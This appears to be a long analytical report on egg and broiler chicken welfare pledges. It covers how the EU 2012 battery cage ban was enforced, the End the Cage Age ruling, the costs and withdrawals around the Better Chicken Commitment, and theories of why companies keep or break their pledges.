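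Counting countries makes the enforcement look faster than it was. Between January 2012 and the Commission's decision to sue, the number of countries that had not complied fell from 14 to two, but the number of illegally caged hens fell by only a little over half, from 46 million to 20 million. The 20 million, all in Italy and Greece, is a campaign group's figure from Compassion in World Farming's *Final days of the battery cage?* (2013) and may be too high. By either measure, most of the decline came before any court had ruled.

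The Court of Justice ruled against Italy on 22 May 2014, in case C-339/13. According to Compassion in World Farming (2014), Italy did not deny that farms were breaking the law. It argued that it hadn't had enough time to prosecute them, which is a poor excuse after a twelve-year transition. WATTAgNet's *Italy found guilty of non-compliance with cage ban* reported that Italy was complying by the time of the ruling and had to pay only legal costs. The Commission had not asked for a fine, according to Farmers Weekly's *Italy avoids fine for breaking EU poultry cage rules*. Greece lost its case in early September 2014 and also paid only costs, though WATTAgNet's *Greece found guilty of being in breach of European cage ban* noted that EU rules allowed for a later fine.

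Compliance can reasonably be considered substantially complete by April 2013, at least when counted by country. Full compliance came later. A British government answer published by Parallel Parliament cites a Commission report of September 2016, by which time every member state was complying with the cage ban as far as the Commission knew. This leaves a little doubt, because the Commission relies heavily on what governments tell it.

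### Farmers who had converted on time

British producers had spent about £400 million, or £25 per hen, replacing their battery cages, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament (2011). If the new housing lasts 15 years and each hen place yields 300 eggs a year, that comes to a little over half a penny per egg, before interest. A farmer who kept his old cages through 2012, in a country that was late to comply with the ban, avoided that cost and could sell his eggs for less.

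The British government warned before the deadline that court action against the late countries would not be enough to protect producers who had converted on time, and the court action did prove slow. The Commission gave assurances that illegal eggs were staying in the country that produced them, according to Farming News' *12 EU-States still using illegal battery cages for laying hens*. But Willmott and Simpson (2012), in *Enforcement of animal welfare directives*, passed on complaints from British constituents that such eggs were still on sale in the UK. Nobody compensated the farmers who had converted on time for the months when their competitors were still using battery cages.

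After the European Commission decided to sue Italy and Greece, the farmers' unions of England and Scotland criticised it for being too slow, according to eFeedLink's *Non-compliance of battery cages in Italy, Greece ruffles feathers in UK* (2013). Farm groups objected again when Greece escaped a fine. Many of these farmers would presumably have preferred no ban in 1999, but once they had paid for new housing, they wanted the law enforced on everybody else, as farmers who have converted their housing in California and Michigan now do.

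### Why compliance became nearly complete

Fines can't be the main reason, because neither country that went to court paid one. The threat of daily fines may have helped, but a government that checked how long these cases usually take would have known that any fine was years away.

Who enforces the rule seems to matter more. The Commission had to press 13 governments, each of which had its own inspectors and could punish farmers. Campaigners have to press companies one at a time over about 700 overdue pledges, and they have no right to enter a barn. The directive also made farms easy to find, because governments had to register every farm it covered and give each a number for tracing its eggs. Governments also had to report on their inspections every year. Battery cages are also hard to hide during an inspection.

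These arrangements have kept working reasonably well. SIVeMP Veneto's *Controlli ufficiali legati alla tutela del benessere delle galline ovaiole* summarises a Commission report based on audits of nine member states in 2021. The report concluded that official inspections largely enforced the EU's rules on laying hens, although conditions still varied between countries.

The late countries also could not change the deadline themselves. Spain had to ask for its extension, which the Commission could refuse, whereas Kroger and Ahold Delhaize simply announced new dates. European farmers could therefore count on the ban in a way that American farmers could not count on an order from Walmart, even if many European farmers waited until the last year to act.

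Binding law doesn't always get this result, even in the EU. Most pigs there still have their tails docked, although EU law has long forbidden routine docking. The law allows exceptions where farmers can show a need, and inspectors have to judge whether that need is real, while the cage ban left them much less to judge.

It also asked for less than a cage-free pledge does. A farmer could comply by buying a better cage.

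### The hens that moved to enriched cages

Many farmers switched to enriched cages. In 2025, 13 years after the ban, these cages held about 135.2 million hens, or 34.5% of the EU flock, according to Commission figures in FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*. The directive requires at least 600 cm² of usable space per hen in these cages, slightly less than a sheet of A4 paper. On the Dutch welfare scale that Bollard used, moving a hen from a battery cage to an enriched cage improved her welfare less than half as much as moving her to the lowest-scoring cage-free barn.

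So near-total compliance with the directive still left more than a third of European hens in cages. Some national laws went further. The European Commission (2021) listed Austria and Luxembourg as having already banned enriched cages, with bans due in Germany from 2025, Czechia from 2027, the Belgian region of Wallonia from 2028 and Slovakia from 2030. France had banned them only in new or refurbished farms.

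The compromise may also have made it harder to ban enriched cages. A farmer who bought them in 2011 to comply with the law has a new investment to protect, and a fair complaint if he is then required to replace them early. Britain, which has left the EU, is now debating this. Its government has proposed phasing out enriched cages by January 2032, twenty years after the battery cage ban, but had not made a final decision by late November 2026.

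### The wider ban promised for 2023

In 2018 campaigners started "End the Cage Age", a European citizens' initiative, which is a formal petition that the Commission must consider if it gets a million signatures. The petition got about 1.4 million. On 30 June 2021 the Commission said it would propose a law by the end of 2023 against cages for hens, pigs, calves, rabbits and the other animals named in the petition.

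The Commission did not make the proposal. In February 2024 it told the organisers of the End the Cage Age initiative that it still intended to act, but it gave no new date, and they sued. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled in their favour, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European citizens' initiative 'End the Cage Age'* (2026). The judges found that the Commission had broken the law by letting its timetable expire without publishing a new one, but they did not order it to propose a ban. The headline of Apelblat (2026), *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'*, makes the ruling sound broader than it was.

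The Commission has to publish a timetable only as long as it still intends to act. It could therefore end that duty by formally withdrawing its promise, according to a Politico report relayed in UA.News' *EU court finds European Commission inactive on cage ban*. Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods got out of their pledges the same way, by deleting them. Compassion in World Farming, which led the case, says the Commission has confirmed in writing that it won't withdraw. The judges set no date for the new timetable, and the Commission can still appeal on points of law.

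Before the ruling, the Commission had made a new, narrower promise. In its July 2026 Livestock Strategy, it said it would propose revised rules for laying hens and meat chickens by the end of the year, and for pigs in 2027. The strategy creates no legal obligation, according to Food Ingredients First's *EU Livestock Strategy revives cage-free farming push as Brussels targets protein security*. There is still no date for proposals covering calves, rabbits, ducks and other caged animals.

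A draft of the hen proposal leaked in November. Like the 1999 directive, it would stop new cages early and phase out existing ones slowly. New and refurbished farms would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect, and existing cage farms would have 12 years, which could mean 2040 if the law takes effect in 2028. According to the draft, production costs would rise by about 0.3 euro cents per egg, a third of which comes from a separate ban on killing male chicks, and egg prices would rise by about half a percent. If the cost estimate is an average over all eggs, including the two-thirds that are already cage-free, the farmers who have to convert would face a much larger increase.

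Campaigners want a shorter transition. On 3 December, the Austrian group VGT (2026) protested against the 12-year period outside the Commission's office in Vienna, arguing that it would disadvantage farmers who had already converted. The Commission had not yet published the proposal. It planned to adopt it on 9 December, according to Infobae's *El fin de las jaulas en las granjas, cada vez más cerca* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, and could change the dates.

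## The Better Chicken Commitment for broilers

The Commission's revised rules are also meant to cover broilers, the chickens raised for meat. Campaigners have been trying to improve broilers' lives through a second company pledge, the Better Chicken Commitment, which American groups launched in 2016 and European groups adapted a year later. By February 2026, companies had fulfilled only 6% of the broiler pledges due by the end of 2025, compared with 64% for eggs, according to Faunalytics. About 76% of the companies with those deadlines had not publicly reported any progress. More than 350 further pledges are due in 2026.

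### The requirements

A company that signs the commitment agrees to change five things about all the chicken it buys. The table summarises the American and British texts published by the Better Chicken Commitment.

| | American version | European version |
|---|---|---|
| Space | At most 6 lb of live bird per sq ft (29 kg/m²), no cages | At most 30 kg/m², no cages or multi-tier systems |
| Breed | From an approved list of slower-growing breeds | From a similar list |
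| Barn | 3 inches of loose litter, 8 hours of light and 6 of darkness, at least one perch, platform or straw bale per 1,000 birds or per 1,000 sq ft | Natural light, 2 m of perch and two pecking materials per 1,000 birds, limits on air pollution |
| Slaughter | Gas stunning in several stages | Gas stunning, or electrical stunning without hanging conscious birds upside down |
| Checks | Outside audit and yearly public report | The same |

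The American version originally set a 2024 deadline for everything except breed, which was due in 2026, according to Compassion in World Farming's *The Better Chicken Commitment (BCC)*. The European version set 2026 for every part. Both have since become more flexible. The American text now leaves the dates blank, and companies have given themselves three to seven years. According to the Better Chicken Commitment's British page, companies that signed after 2023 can agree on a later date with a campaign group if they publish it and set milestones.

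Stocking density is the weight of live birds on a given area of floor, so it peaks just before slaughter. The American commitment requires a square foot of floor for a six-pound bird at that point. Farmers can make room by "thinning", or sending some of the flock to slaughter early, but the European commitment allows this only once per flock.

EU law permits stocking densities of up to 42 kg/m², according to Compassion in World Farming. At a typical slaughter weight of 2.5 kg, each bird has about 600 cm², the same as a hen's usable space in an enriched cage. Under the commitment's limit, each bird has about 830 cm².

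Breed matters because farmers have bred ordinary broilers to gain weight very fast. A 2021 study cited in UKHospitality's *Hospitality industry launches sustainable chicken forum to drive welfare and sustainability progress* found that ordinary broilers gained 65 grams a day and went to slaughter at 38.7 days, weighing 2.52 kg. Slower-growing birds gained 53 grams a day and lived 5.5 days longer, but ended up 8% lighter. Farmers therefore feed and house each slower-growing bird for longer and get less chicken from it.

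### What the changes cost

The most quoted cost estimate comes from ADAS's *Costs and implications of the European Chicken Commitment in the EU* (2024), commissioned by AVEC, the European poultry industry's trade body. It found that the commitment would raise the cost of producing a kilogram of chicken meat by 37.5%, from €2.02 to about €2.78. AVEC's German member argued that this was too low because barns, hatcheries and slaughterhouses would have spare capacity that still had to be paid for. It put the increase at 54.2%, according to Poultry World's *Transition to European Chicken Commitment has a major impact*. Faunalytics cites a much lower range of 6% to 22%, based on global data.

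The estimates disagree partly because some measure cost per kilogram of live bird, while ADAS measures it per kilogram of meat. Slower-growing birds yield less meat for their weight, so the cost increase is larger per kilogram of meat. Restaurants buy meat, so ADAS's measure is more useful, even though the industry paid for the study.

In percentage terms, these estimates overlap with those for cage-free eggs, which range from 8% to 36%. But on ADAS's figures, the commitment would add 11 euro cents to the cost of producing a 150-gram portion of chicken, while going cage-free added less than two US cents to the cost of an egg in mid-2025. Some of these companies also sell mostly chicken. KFC buys about 40 million chickens a year in the United Kingdom and Ireland, according to Compassion in World Farming's *Tell KFC to stop serving Frankenchickens*. If each yields 1.5 kg of meat, the commitment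 would add about €45 million a year to the cost of producing them.

Chains that use only part of the bird also have trouble spreading the added cost. Suppose a chain serves only breast fillets, and breast is a third of the meat. The farmer still has to raise the whole bird to the higher standard. If nobody will pay extra for the legs and wings, the breast has to cover the entire added cost, and the same portion now costs 34 cents more. A supermarket can spread the cost more easily because it can sell whole birds and every cut, and put the rest into ready meals. Egg buyers seldom have this problem, because most of them use the whole egg.

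Shoppers might be willing to pay more for slower-growing breeds. One study that Faunalytics describes estimated that prices would have to rise by 8.5% to cover the switch, and that consumers would accept a rise of 14.3%. As with eggs, such answers may not match what people buy, and they depend heavily on what people have just read. In another study, 45% of those who saw favourable coverage of slower-growing chickens said they would pay over a dollar more per pound, while nobody who saw unfavourable coverage would pay more than 40 cents extra.

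### Which parts companies have met

Compassion in World Farming tracks the largest European signatories in a yearly report, ChickenTrack. The latest edition, published in March 2026, covers 107 companies that use more than 794 million chickens a year, according to Ethical Marketing News' *ChickenTrack 2025 Shows Steady Progress on Broiler Welfare*. Seventy-six of the companies had reported some progress.

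Ten companies had fully met the requirement for natural light, nine for enrichment, eight for gas stunning and eight for stocking density. Another 31 were less than 20% compliant on stocking density. Companies had made the least progress on breed. Nine had switched at least half their chicken to slower-growing breeds, up from three a year earlier, but 36 had switched less than 10%. Seventeen of those 36 had switched none, including the caterer Compass Group and Papa Johns.

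Compassion in World Farming's *About Chickens* explains that these figures come from what the companies publish, can be up to two years old and sometimes cover only fresh chicken. Whether a figure covers other products too can make a large difference. In the 2024 edition, all of Marks & Spencer's fresh chicken met the commitment, yet the company scored 31% on stocking density, presumably because the score also covered its sandwiches and ready meals. It reached 100% the next year.

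World Animal Protection's *The Pecking Order 2025*, which grades fast-food chains, gave a more negative assessment. It found only limited improvement since the scorecard began, most of it from a few companies.

American progress is harder to follow. Only 12 of 220 companies with pledges disclosed any progress in 2021, according to Faunalytics' *Corporations Report On Chicken Welfare Improvements*. The table in Whole Foods Market's *Statement on Broiler Chicken Welfare* gives 100% for space, litter, light and enrichment in every year since 2022, and 86% for gas stunning in 2025, but omits breed. The chicken producer Perdue promises on the commitment's website to supply chicken that meets "all 2024 animal welfare criteria". Those exclude breed, which was a 2026 criterion, so the promise doesn't cover the whole commitment.

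The same split between breed and everything else appears across British chicken farming. The estimates in the next table come from *THL UK's reflections on the Sustainable Chicken Forum*, published by The Humane League UK.

| | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common stocking density | 38 kg/m², about 95% of production | 30 kg/m², about 80% of production |
| Chickens with natural light and enrichment | Very few | About 95% |
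| Slower-growing breeds | 4–5% | About 10% |
| Chickens killed per year | About 1 billion | Over 1.2 billion |

The Humane League UK wants credit for these changes, and its 80% estimate comes from industry contacts rather than official statistics. But the restaurants' trade body agrees that suppliers have been moving to 30 kg/m². If the estimates are roughly right, hundreds of millions of chickens a year have more space and daylight, which the 6% fulfilment rate barely reflects.

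Many of the companies responsible never signed the commitment. According to Compassion in World Farming, Marks & Spencer and Waitrose are the only British supermarkets that did. But after Sainsbury's adopted the 30 kg limit for its fresh chicken, seven other supermarkets followed, adopting the limit but not the commitment's other requirements.

### The restaurant companies that left

On 19 February 2026 eight British restaurant companies withdrew from the commitment together, according to eFeedLink (2026). They own or franchise 18 brands, including KFC, Nando's, Burger King, Wagamama, Pizza Hut, Popeyes and Wingstop. They set up the Sustainable Chicken Forum in its place, with support from their trade body, UKHospitality. Prezzo and Unilever withdrew too, though neither is on the forum's list of members. KFC had already dropped its promise on breed in 2024.

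The forum said its members were leaving after "significant progress". That fairly describes Nando's. Even Compassion in World Farming's *Tell Nando's to stop serving Frankenchickens*, a page asking supporters to complain to the company, acknowledges that Nando's had met four of the commitment's six parts (the European text counts compliance with EU law as the sixth) and had very nearly met the one on stocking density. The phrase doesn't fit Burger King, which was below 20% on each of space, breed, light and enrichment. KFC had switched 0.7% of its chicken to slower-growing breeds.

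Forum members promise to keep improving welfare and to keep reporting through their existing channels. They have not agreed on a stocking density, a list of breeds or a date, so nobody will be able to show that a member has broken that promise.

Compassion in World Farming had offered companies more time, but these eight left anyway, which suggests they objected to the breed requirement itself and would have objected in 2030 as well. Leaving as a group also protected them, because a chain that dropped the pledge alone would have been an obvious target for a campaign, and its competitors could have advertised that they were still committed. The Humane League UK accused the companies of colluding to escape their responsibilities.

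Other campaigners were just as angry. The head of Anima International said the decision was "about money and nothing else", according to Plant Based News' *Frankenchickens*. The Grocer reported that the RSPCA, Compassion in World Farming and The Humane League UK had written an open letter asking the companies to reinstate their pledges. By the autumn, supporters of Compassion in World Farming were emailing KFC, Nando's and Wagamama one at a time. KFC remains signed up in many other countries, though in Germany and Denmark it was also below 20% on all four farm standards.

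### The restaurants' reasons

The companies gave two main reasons, emissions and supply, and took most of their figures from the ADAS study. The study estimated that each kilogram of meat produced under the commitment would cause 24.4% more greenhouse gas emissions and need about 35% more water, mainly because the birds live longer and eat more.

Campaigners haven't really refuted this. In Poultry World's *Animal welfare group clashes with European poultry trade organisation*, Tracey Jones of Compassion in World Farming conceded that the switch raises costs and may harm the environment, though she said companies could reduce the damage by changing how they farm. Her group's *Eat less chicken to mitigate environmental impact of BCC* offers another answer. A chain that sold 20% less chicken would cancel out the extra emissions, but KFC seems unlikely to agree to that.

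The emissions argument would be more persuasive if the companies applied it to their own growth. The number of chickens killed in Britain has risen by about a fifth since 2017, which adds nearly as much to emissions as switching to the commitment's standards would. Some of that chicken probably replaced beef, which is worse for the climate. Even so, the companies treat the emissions from slower-growing birds as a reason to stop the switch, while UKHospitality presents soaring demand for chicken as something its members have to meet.

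UKHospitality's notes say that moving to slower-growing breeds across Europe would cut poultry production by 44%. This is misleading, because Agriland's *Better Chicken Commitment may increase broiler production costs by 37.5%* describes the 44% as the fall in output from Europe's existing barns under the full standard, which includes a lower stocking density. Reducing the density from 42 to 30 kg/m² cuts the live weight in a barn by 29%, whatever the breed, and most British farms have already gone down to 30. ADAS also calculated that Europe would need 9,692 more poultry houses, at a cost of €8.24 billion, to keep production at its present level.

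Building them is hard in Britain because councils often reject planning applications for large chicken farms, according to UKHospitality. Slower-growing chickens are also scarce, making up 5% to 10% of British production, or 60 to 120 million birds a year. KFC alone would need about 40 million, so it could not have switched in 2026 without taking much of the supply that other buyers use.

But KFC signed in 2019, so it had seven years to place the orders that would have persuaded farmers to raise more slower-growing birds.

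### The evidence on breed and welfare

The RSPCA calls fast growth the biggest welfare problem in British farming because it affects so many animals. Webb (2026), in *Row breaks out over ‘disastrous’ chicken welfare plan*, reports the charity's warning that fast-growing chickens are at risk of heart conditions and lameness. Compassion in World Farming argues that the other improvements can't work as intended without a change of breed, since a bird that has trouble walking benefits little from extra space or a perch.

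Adrian Knoetze, a poultry vet whose comments UKHospitality published, replied that focusing on breed could distract from how well farmers manage their flocks and sheds. The forum also cited the 2021 growth figures as evidence that some slower-growing breeds differ little from ordinary ones. That argument is hard to reconcile with its main case, because switching breeds should not be ruinous if the birds are nearly the same.

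Dutch records provide some of the better evidence. Conventional flocks received 10 to 12 daily doses of antibiotics per bird between 2022 and 2024, while slower-growing flocks received fewer than two, according to Faunalytics' *The Impact Of The European Chicken Commitment*, a summary of research at Wageningen University. Farmers give antibiotics to sick birds, so this is a strong sign that the slower-growing flocks were healthier. Those flocks also had more space, so breed may not explain the whole difference. The same research found that slower-growing birds excrete 37% more phosphorus per kilogram of meat, a drawback the restaurants could have cited.

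Faunalytics also cites an estimate that spending an extra dollar per kilogram on chicken raised to the commitment's standards spares birds between 15 and 100 hours of intense pain. The wide range reflects how hard it is to measure pain in chickens, but even 15 hours is a lot of suffering avoided for the money.

### Waitrose and the Norwegian chains

By 2023 Waitrose had met the requirements for space, light, enrichment and slaughter but, like Nando's, still had to change breeds. In 2024 only 14% of its chicken came from slower-growing breeds. A year later all of it did. SupermarketNews' *Waitrose Chicken Meets Higher Welfare Standards* reports that this covers all own-brand chicken, including frozen chicken and chicken used as an ingredient.

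The jump from 14% to 100% shows how quickly a buyer can change breeds once it has arranged the supply. The new breed can arrive with the next delivery of chicks and be raised in existing barns, so a poor progress figure a year before the deadline doesn't prove that a company will fail.

Waitrose did have advantages. Its customers are better off than most, and it can use every part of the bird. It also introduced a welfare label at the same time, so shoppers could see what they were paying for, whereas a diner at Nando's can't tell from the meal how the chicken was raised.

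The other two companies in ChickenTrack that meet the whole commitment are Norwegian. The chicken producer Norsk Kylling met it in 2022, and the supermarket chain REMA 1000, which worked with it on the change, has since met it too. Compassion in World Farming's *Better Chicken* uses the pair as a case study. A retailer and a producer that plan together can agree in advance how many birds to raise and where each cut will go. The producer also doesn't have to fear investing for a customer who never orders, a fear that held back egg farmers.

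The rest of Norway now plans to phase out fast-growing chickens by 2027, according to Plant Based News. Norway raises about 70 million chickens a year, less than twice what KFC buys in the United Kingdom and Ireland, so the change affects fewer birds than a national phase-out might suggest. In Denmark, nine political parties have pledged to work towards a ban on fast-growing breeds, according to Restaurant Online's *Denmark is moving to ban frankenchickens. UK food businesses should take note* (2026), but this pledge is vague.

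Advocates also point to the Netherlands, where Faunalytics says the entire chicken industry has met a higher standard than the commitment's. That can't be literally true, because Dutch antibiotic records still included conventional flocks in 2024.

French companies have partly met the commitment. The supermarket group Casino has reached at least 50% on each of the four farm standards, and the restaurant group Big Mamma meets every requirement in France except the outside audit.

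### How the two demands differ

Age and attention explain some of the gap between the egg and broiler pledges. Campaigners have been asking companies to go cage-free since at least the early 2000s, while the broiler pledge is ten years old and few groups outside Europe and North America have campaigned for it. Laws in Europe and several American states also supported the egg pledges, whereas the EU still lets farmers raise fast-growing chickens at 42 kg/m².

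The design of the broiler pledge also made it easier to abandon. A cage-free pledge requires one change, and a company that is 80% of the way there usually only has to buy more of the same eggs. The Better Chicken Commitment requires several changes that vary widely in difficulty, and a company can leave the most expensive for last. Nando's had done most of the work, but its pledge still counted as unfulfilled, the same as that of a company that had done nothing. By leaving, it lost very little public credit and avoided the most expensive change.

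If campaigners had asked for space and daylight first and made breed a separate pledge, they would probably have a much higher fulfilment rate. But if the RSPCA is right about fast growth, the first pledge would have left out the change that matters most to the birds. The American version set the breed deadline two years after the first deadline, and as a result Perdue's offer includes only the changes due by the first.

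A change of breed is also easier to undo than a change of housing. An egg farmer who has paid for an aviary has a reason to defend the new standard, but a chicken farmer can return to a fast-growing breed with the next flock, about six weeks later. Waitrose, which switched breeds in a year, could switch back just as fast.

Finally, few people know what breed of chicken they eat, though most know what a cage is. In a January 2026 survey of 754 people by The Humane League UK, a large majority said chicken welfare mattered to them, but far fewer had heard of fast-growing breeds. The group now says it relied too heavily on its experience with eggs and overestimated how quickly broiler pledges would lead to change without widespread public pressure. It plans to spend the coming year trying to make breed a public issue. Campaigners in Britain began doing the same for cages in the 1960s, long before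 they asked companies for pledges.

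## Why some companies kept their pledges and others did not

In January 2026 the Open Wing Alliance listed the restaurant chain Wagamama among companies reporting good progress on cage-free eggs. A month later Wagamama left the Better Chicken Commitment. Its managers, customers and critics were much the same in both cases, so none of these factors can explain why it stuck with one pledge and gave up the other. The most likely reason is that higher-welfare chicken costs far more than cage-free eggs.

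Cost and the risk of being punished for breaking a pledge also explain a good part of the wider record of kept and broken pledges. A pledge's wording and whether the company regularly publishes figures explain less. The table's entries for cost and renewed pressure are rough judgements, and most of the outcomes are based on companies' own figures.

| Case | Cost of keeping it | Wording | Public reporting | Renewed pressure | Legal backing | Outcome |
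|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald's, American eggs | Moderate | Firm date | Occasional | Likely | Some states | Kept two years early |
| Costco | High | No date | Yes | Likely | Some states | Kept |
| Subway, North America | Low | Firm date, later hedged | None from 2020 to 2025 | Five-month campaign | Some states | Apparently kept |
| Chick-fil-A | Moderate | Firm date | None | On a list of laggards | Some states | In doubt |
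| Walmart | High | Three conditions | Yearly | Likely | Some states | Missed, no new date |
| Kroger | High | Firm date | Regular | Two campaigns in 2026 | Some states | Cut to 70% by 2030 |
| Target | High | One condition | Regular | Direct pressure | Some states | Missed, now 2030 |
| Ahold Delhaize | High | Firm date | Sales figures only from 2026 | 15-month campaign | Few of its states | Missed, now 2032 |
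| Unilever, outside Europe and North America | High | Firm date | By region | Protests after it withdrew | Little | Dropped |
| Waitrose, broilers | Very high | Firm date, detailed | Yes | Possible | None | Kept |
| Eight British restaurant companies, broilers | Very high | Firm date, detailed | Mostly | Spread across the group | None | Dropped together |
| European egg farms, 2012 ban | Moderate | Set by law | Through governments | Lawsuits against governments | Full | Complied, some late |

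### Cost

The total cost of switching to cage-free eggs matters less than its share of the price customers see. At 19 cents extra per dozen, converting 2 billion eggs would cost McDonald's about $32 million a year. Kroger's cost would be fairly close, at most about $57 million, based on a campaigner's estimate of the hens it leaves in cages. But the premium is only 0.4% of the price of a $4 sandwich with one egg (1.6 cents), compared with about 8% of the price of a $2.25 carton (19 cents). Few people would leave McDonald's over 1.6 cents, but a grocer has some reason to fear that shoppers will notice a more expensive carton.

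Three retailers that sell eggs by the carton did better than this suggests. Costco has met its pledge, Vox reports that BJ's Wholesale has mostly met its own, and Sam's Club is two-thirds of the way there. All three are warehouse clubs, which stock few products and charge for membership, so their customers are probably less likely to go elsewhere for one cheaper item. Chick-fil-A has done worse than expected, since its costs should be similar to McDonald's but it still can't say whether it will meet its pledge. Waitrose paid for the most expensive change, though its customers are richer than those of most retailers.

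Local supply also affects cost, but companies in the same market have had very different results. In Greater China, Marriott reported that 59% of egg spending at the hotels it manages was cage-free in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz, while IHG counted none of its hotels there as meeting its egg standard. Spending overstates Marriott's progress because cage-free eggs cost more. If they cost 80% to 300% more, as Faunalytics reports for developing markets, they made up between 27% and 45% of the eggs Marriott bought, which is still a large share.

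### The threat of another campaign

The Stanford economist David Baron uses the term "private politics" for campaigns to change a company's practices without relying on lawmaking or law enforcement. In *Going Head to Head* (2003), he argues that companies are most vulnerable to these campaigns when their consumers can easily switch brands. Multinationals are vulnerable too, because a decision in one country can set off protests in another.

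Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, turned the idea into a simple model. An activist makes a demand, offers a reward *r* for meeting it and threatens harm *h* for refusing. Let π(x₀) be the company's profit if it carries on as before and π(x_D) its profit if it does what the activist wants. The company gives in when

π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h.

In other words, the praise it gains and the harm it avoids must together be worth at least the profit it gives up.

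The model has only one period, and a company that gives in changes its practices within it. A cage-free pledge plays out over ten years, so the company's incentives change between signing and the deadline. Signing costs almost nothing, so nearly any company should do it. By the deadline, the reward for signing is long past and keeping the pledge would reduce profits, while the harm from breaking it may never come. Suppose Kroger would lose $57 million a year by finishing the change and thinks it has a one-in-four chance of facing a serious campaign if it doesn't. Keeping the pledge would make financial sense only if the campaign threatened at least about $228 million a year in damage.

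Subway fits this pattern well. It buys relatively few eggs for its size, and it gave in after five months of protests. Ahold Delhaize also fits, because it agreed to milestones and yearly figures, which cost little, but did not give up the later deadline.

Kroger fits this explanation poorly, because it has held out through months of protests at its headquarters. Baron and Diermeier allow for such cases by assuming that some companies are "recalcitrant" and won't give in to any campaign. Their model also implies that a company with a reputation for giving in attracts larger demands and harsher threats. Refusing to meet campaigners could therefore be sensible for Kroger even if this fight costs it more than buying cage-free eggs would. Ten years before McDonald's made its cage-free pledge, Baron and Diermeier named it as a company that had been responsive on animal welfare.

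Other companies kept their pledges without any well-known campaign. According to The Humane League, Danone reached 100% in 2020, Hain Celestial in 2021 and Hershey in 2022. Baron answers such cases by comparing campaigns to the president's veto, which matters far more than the number of vetoes suggests because Congress writes its bills with the veto in mind. That is a fair point, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because it treats any company that finishes unprompted as having feared a campaign and any company that holds out as recalcitrant.

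Timing is a better test of whether the threat from campaigners matters. If it does, companies should act soon after campaigners beat one of their rivals. Target made its new pledge a month after the Ahold settlement, which fits that pattern but doesn't prove that the threat was the reason.

A company that breaks a promise can also be an easier target for campaigners than a company that never made one. Baron describes how the oil company BP built an image as the environmentally responsible oil major, and a Greenpeace campaigner then said Greenpeace was pushing it to fulfil its "implicit promises". In November 2002 BP left a group that was lobbying to open an Arctic wildlife refuge to drilling. Campaigners can put the same kind of pressure on food companies that accepted public praise in 2016, but there are about 700 late pledges and campaigners will not pursue most of them.

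### Policies that never reach the egg buyers

In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt policies partly because outsiders expect them to, and then keep those policies apart from daily work when the two conflict. This is called decoupling. At a food company, for example, the sustainability department could publish a cage-free pledge in good faith while the people who buy eggs go on choosing the cheapest supplier.

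IHG's progress figure is close to a textbook example of decoupling, the gap between a company's formal policy and its practice, because it tracks hotels' policies rather than the eggs they buy. Decoupling also fits the companies that deleted their pledges or never published a figure, since a company whose practice falls short of its policy has good reason to avoid inspection.

Decoupling fits Walmart less well, because a company trying to avoid inspection would be unlikely to publish poor figures every year. The bigger weakness is that decoupling describes a broken pledge but doesn't explain why Costco's egg buyers followed the policy and Kroger's didn't.

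Firm wording ought to make decoupling harder, but the records of Kroger and Costco suggest that it made little difference.

### Barns, contracts and the people in charge

Egg farmers who have converted their barns now defend the state bans because the investment is expensive to undo. Open Philanthropy's Lewis Bollard asked makers of hen housing about their sales at the industry's largest trade show, and almost all of them said they had stopped selling new cages in North America and Europe. These claims deserve some caution because they come from salesmen speaking to someone who funds campaigns against cages. If they are right, farmers on both continents will usually replace a worn-out cage barn with a cage-free one even if supermarkets do nothing. That would help explain why the American cage-free flock has kept growing while so many pledges have failed.

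But these investments bind farmers much more than they bind the companies that made the pledges. Walmart can return to its old orders without having to convert any barns. McDonald's was more constrained because Cargill had offered its farmers long-term contracts that would have been costly to break. Even so, the contracts explain less about why McDonald's wanted to keep its pledge than about how it did. The poor record of the broiler pledges also fits the investment explanation, because a change of breed is easy to undo.

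Someone inside the company also has to turn a ten-year pledge into each year's egg orders. People who work with food companies on cage-free eggs say that a pledge is sometimes a company's first written position on animal welfare, which gives sympathetic staff something to cite when they ask for money. This is plausible, and because a ten-year pledge will often outlast the managers who signed it, it should also matter who replaces them. Outsiders can hardly check whether it does. McDonald's brought its egg farmers together every year, which suggests that someone there was responsible for the target. Two months after a new chief executive arrived, Subway announced that it would fulfill its pledge, but protests had been going on since the spring, so his arrival may have had nothing to do with it. A researcher could learn a lot by asking companies whether their egg buyers' bonuses ever depended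 on the share of eggs that were cage-free.

### Rivals and the law

Companies copied each other when they made the pledges, and some did so again when they broke them. Walmart backed away before Kroger did, and the eight British restaurant companies left the broiler commitment on the same day. But companies in the same business face similar costs, so they would tend to make similar decisions at similar times even if they ignored each other.

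A company that has accepted a higher cost wants its competitors to bear it too. Baron and Diermeier report that after Citigroup gave in to the Rainforest Action Network over its lending, the bank's chief executive offered to phone two rival banks and urge them to do the same.

Aldi is a useful comparison because the same German group runs its British and American stores, and both compete on price. All the shell eggs it sells in Britain are cage-free. In the United States, Vox lists Aldi among the grocers that don't publish their progress, and in March 2026 the animal group Animal Outlook sued it in Washington, D.C. According to Silicon Canals, the complaint alleges that Aldi advertised for a decade that it would switch to 100% cage-free eggs by 2025 while still buying eggs from caged hens. Most of Aldi's large British rivals had already stopped selling caged eggs, so it risked less by doing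 the same there. British shoppers can also see on the carton which eggs come from caged hens, which may have mattered as much.

The law has the strongest record of any explanation in the table. Kroger sells no caged eggs in the seven states that ban them but many elsewhere, although it had the same senior managers, pledge and critics in both places. Shoppers in the seven states may care more about hens, but that alone is unlikely to have made their stores 100% cage-free. If a court accepts the argument in the suit against Aldi, the pledges themselves could gain some legal force, though a grocer can reply that its pledge only described a plan.

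### Why these cases can't settle it

The dozen cases in the table were included because they are well documented, so companies that quietly fulfilled or abandoned their pledges are mostly missing. Campaigners also prefer to target companies they expect to give in, which makes pressure look more effective than it would be against a typical company. Some pressure leaves no public record, because groups negotiate in private and sometimes take a campaign offline as part of a settlement. A company that seems to have fulfilled its pledge unprompted may therefore have been pressured in private.

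*The impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on animal welfare standards*, the Rethink Priorities study of 44 countries that Faunalytics describes, concerns whether pledges work on average, so it can't show why one company kept its pledge and another didn't. Rethink Priorities also had only "moderate confidence" in its findings.

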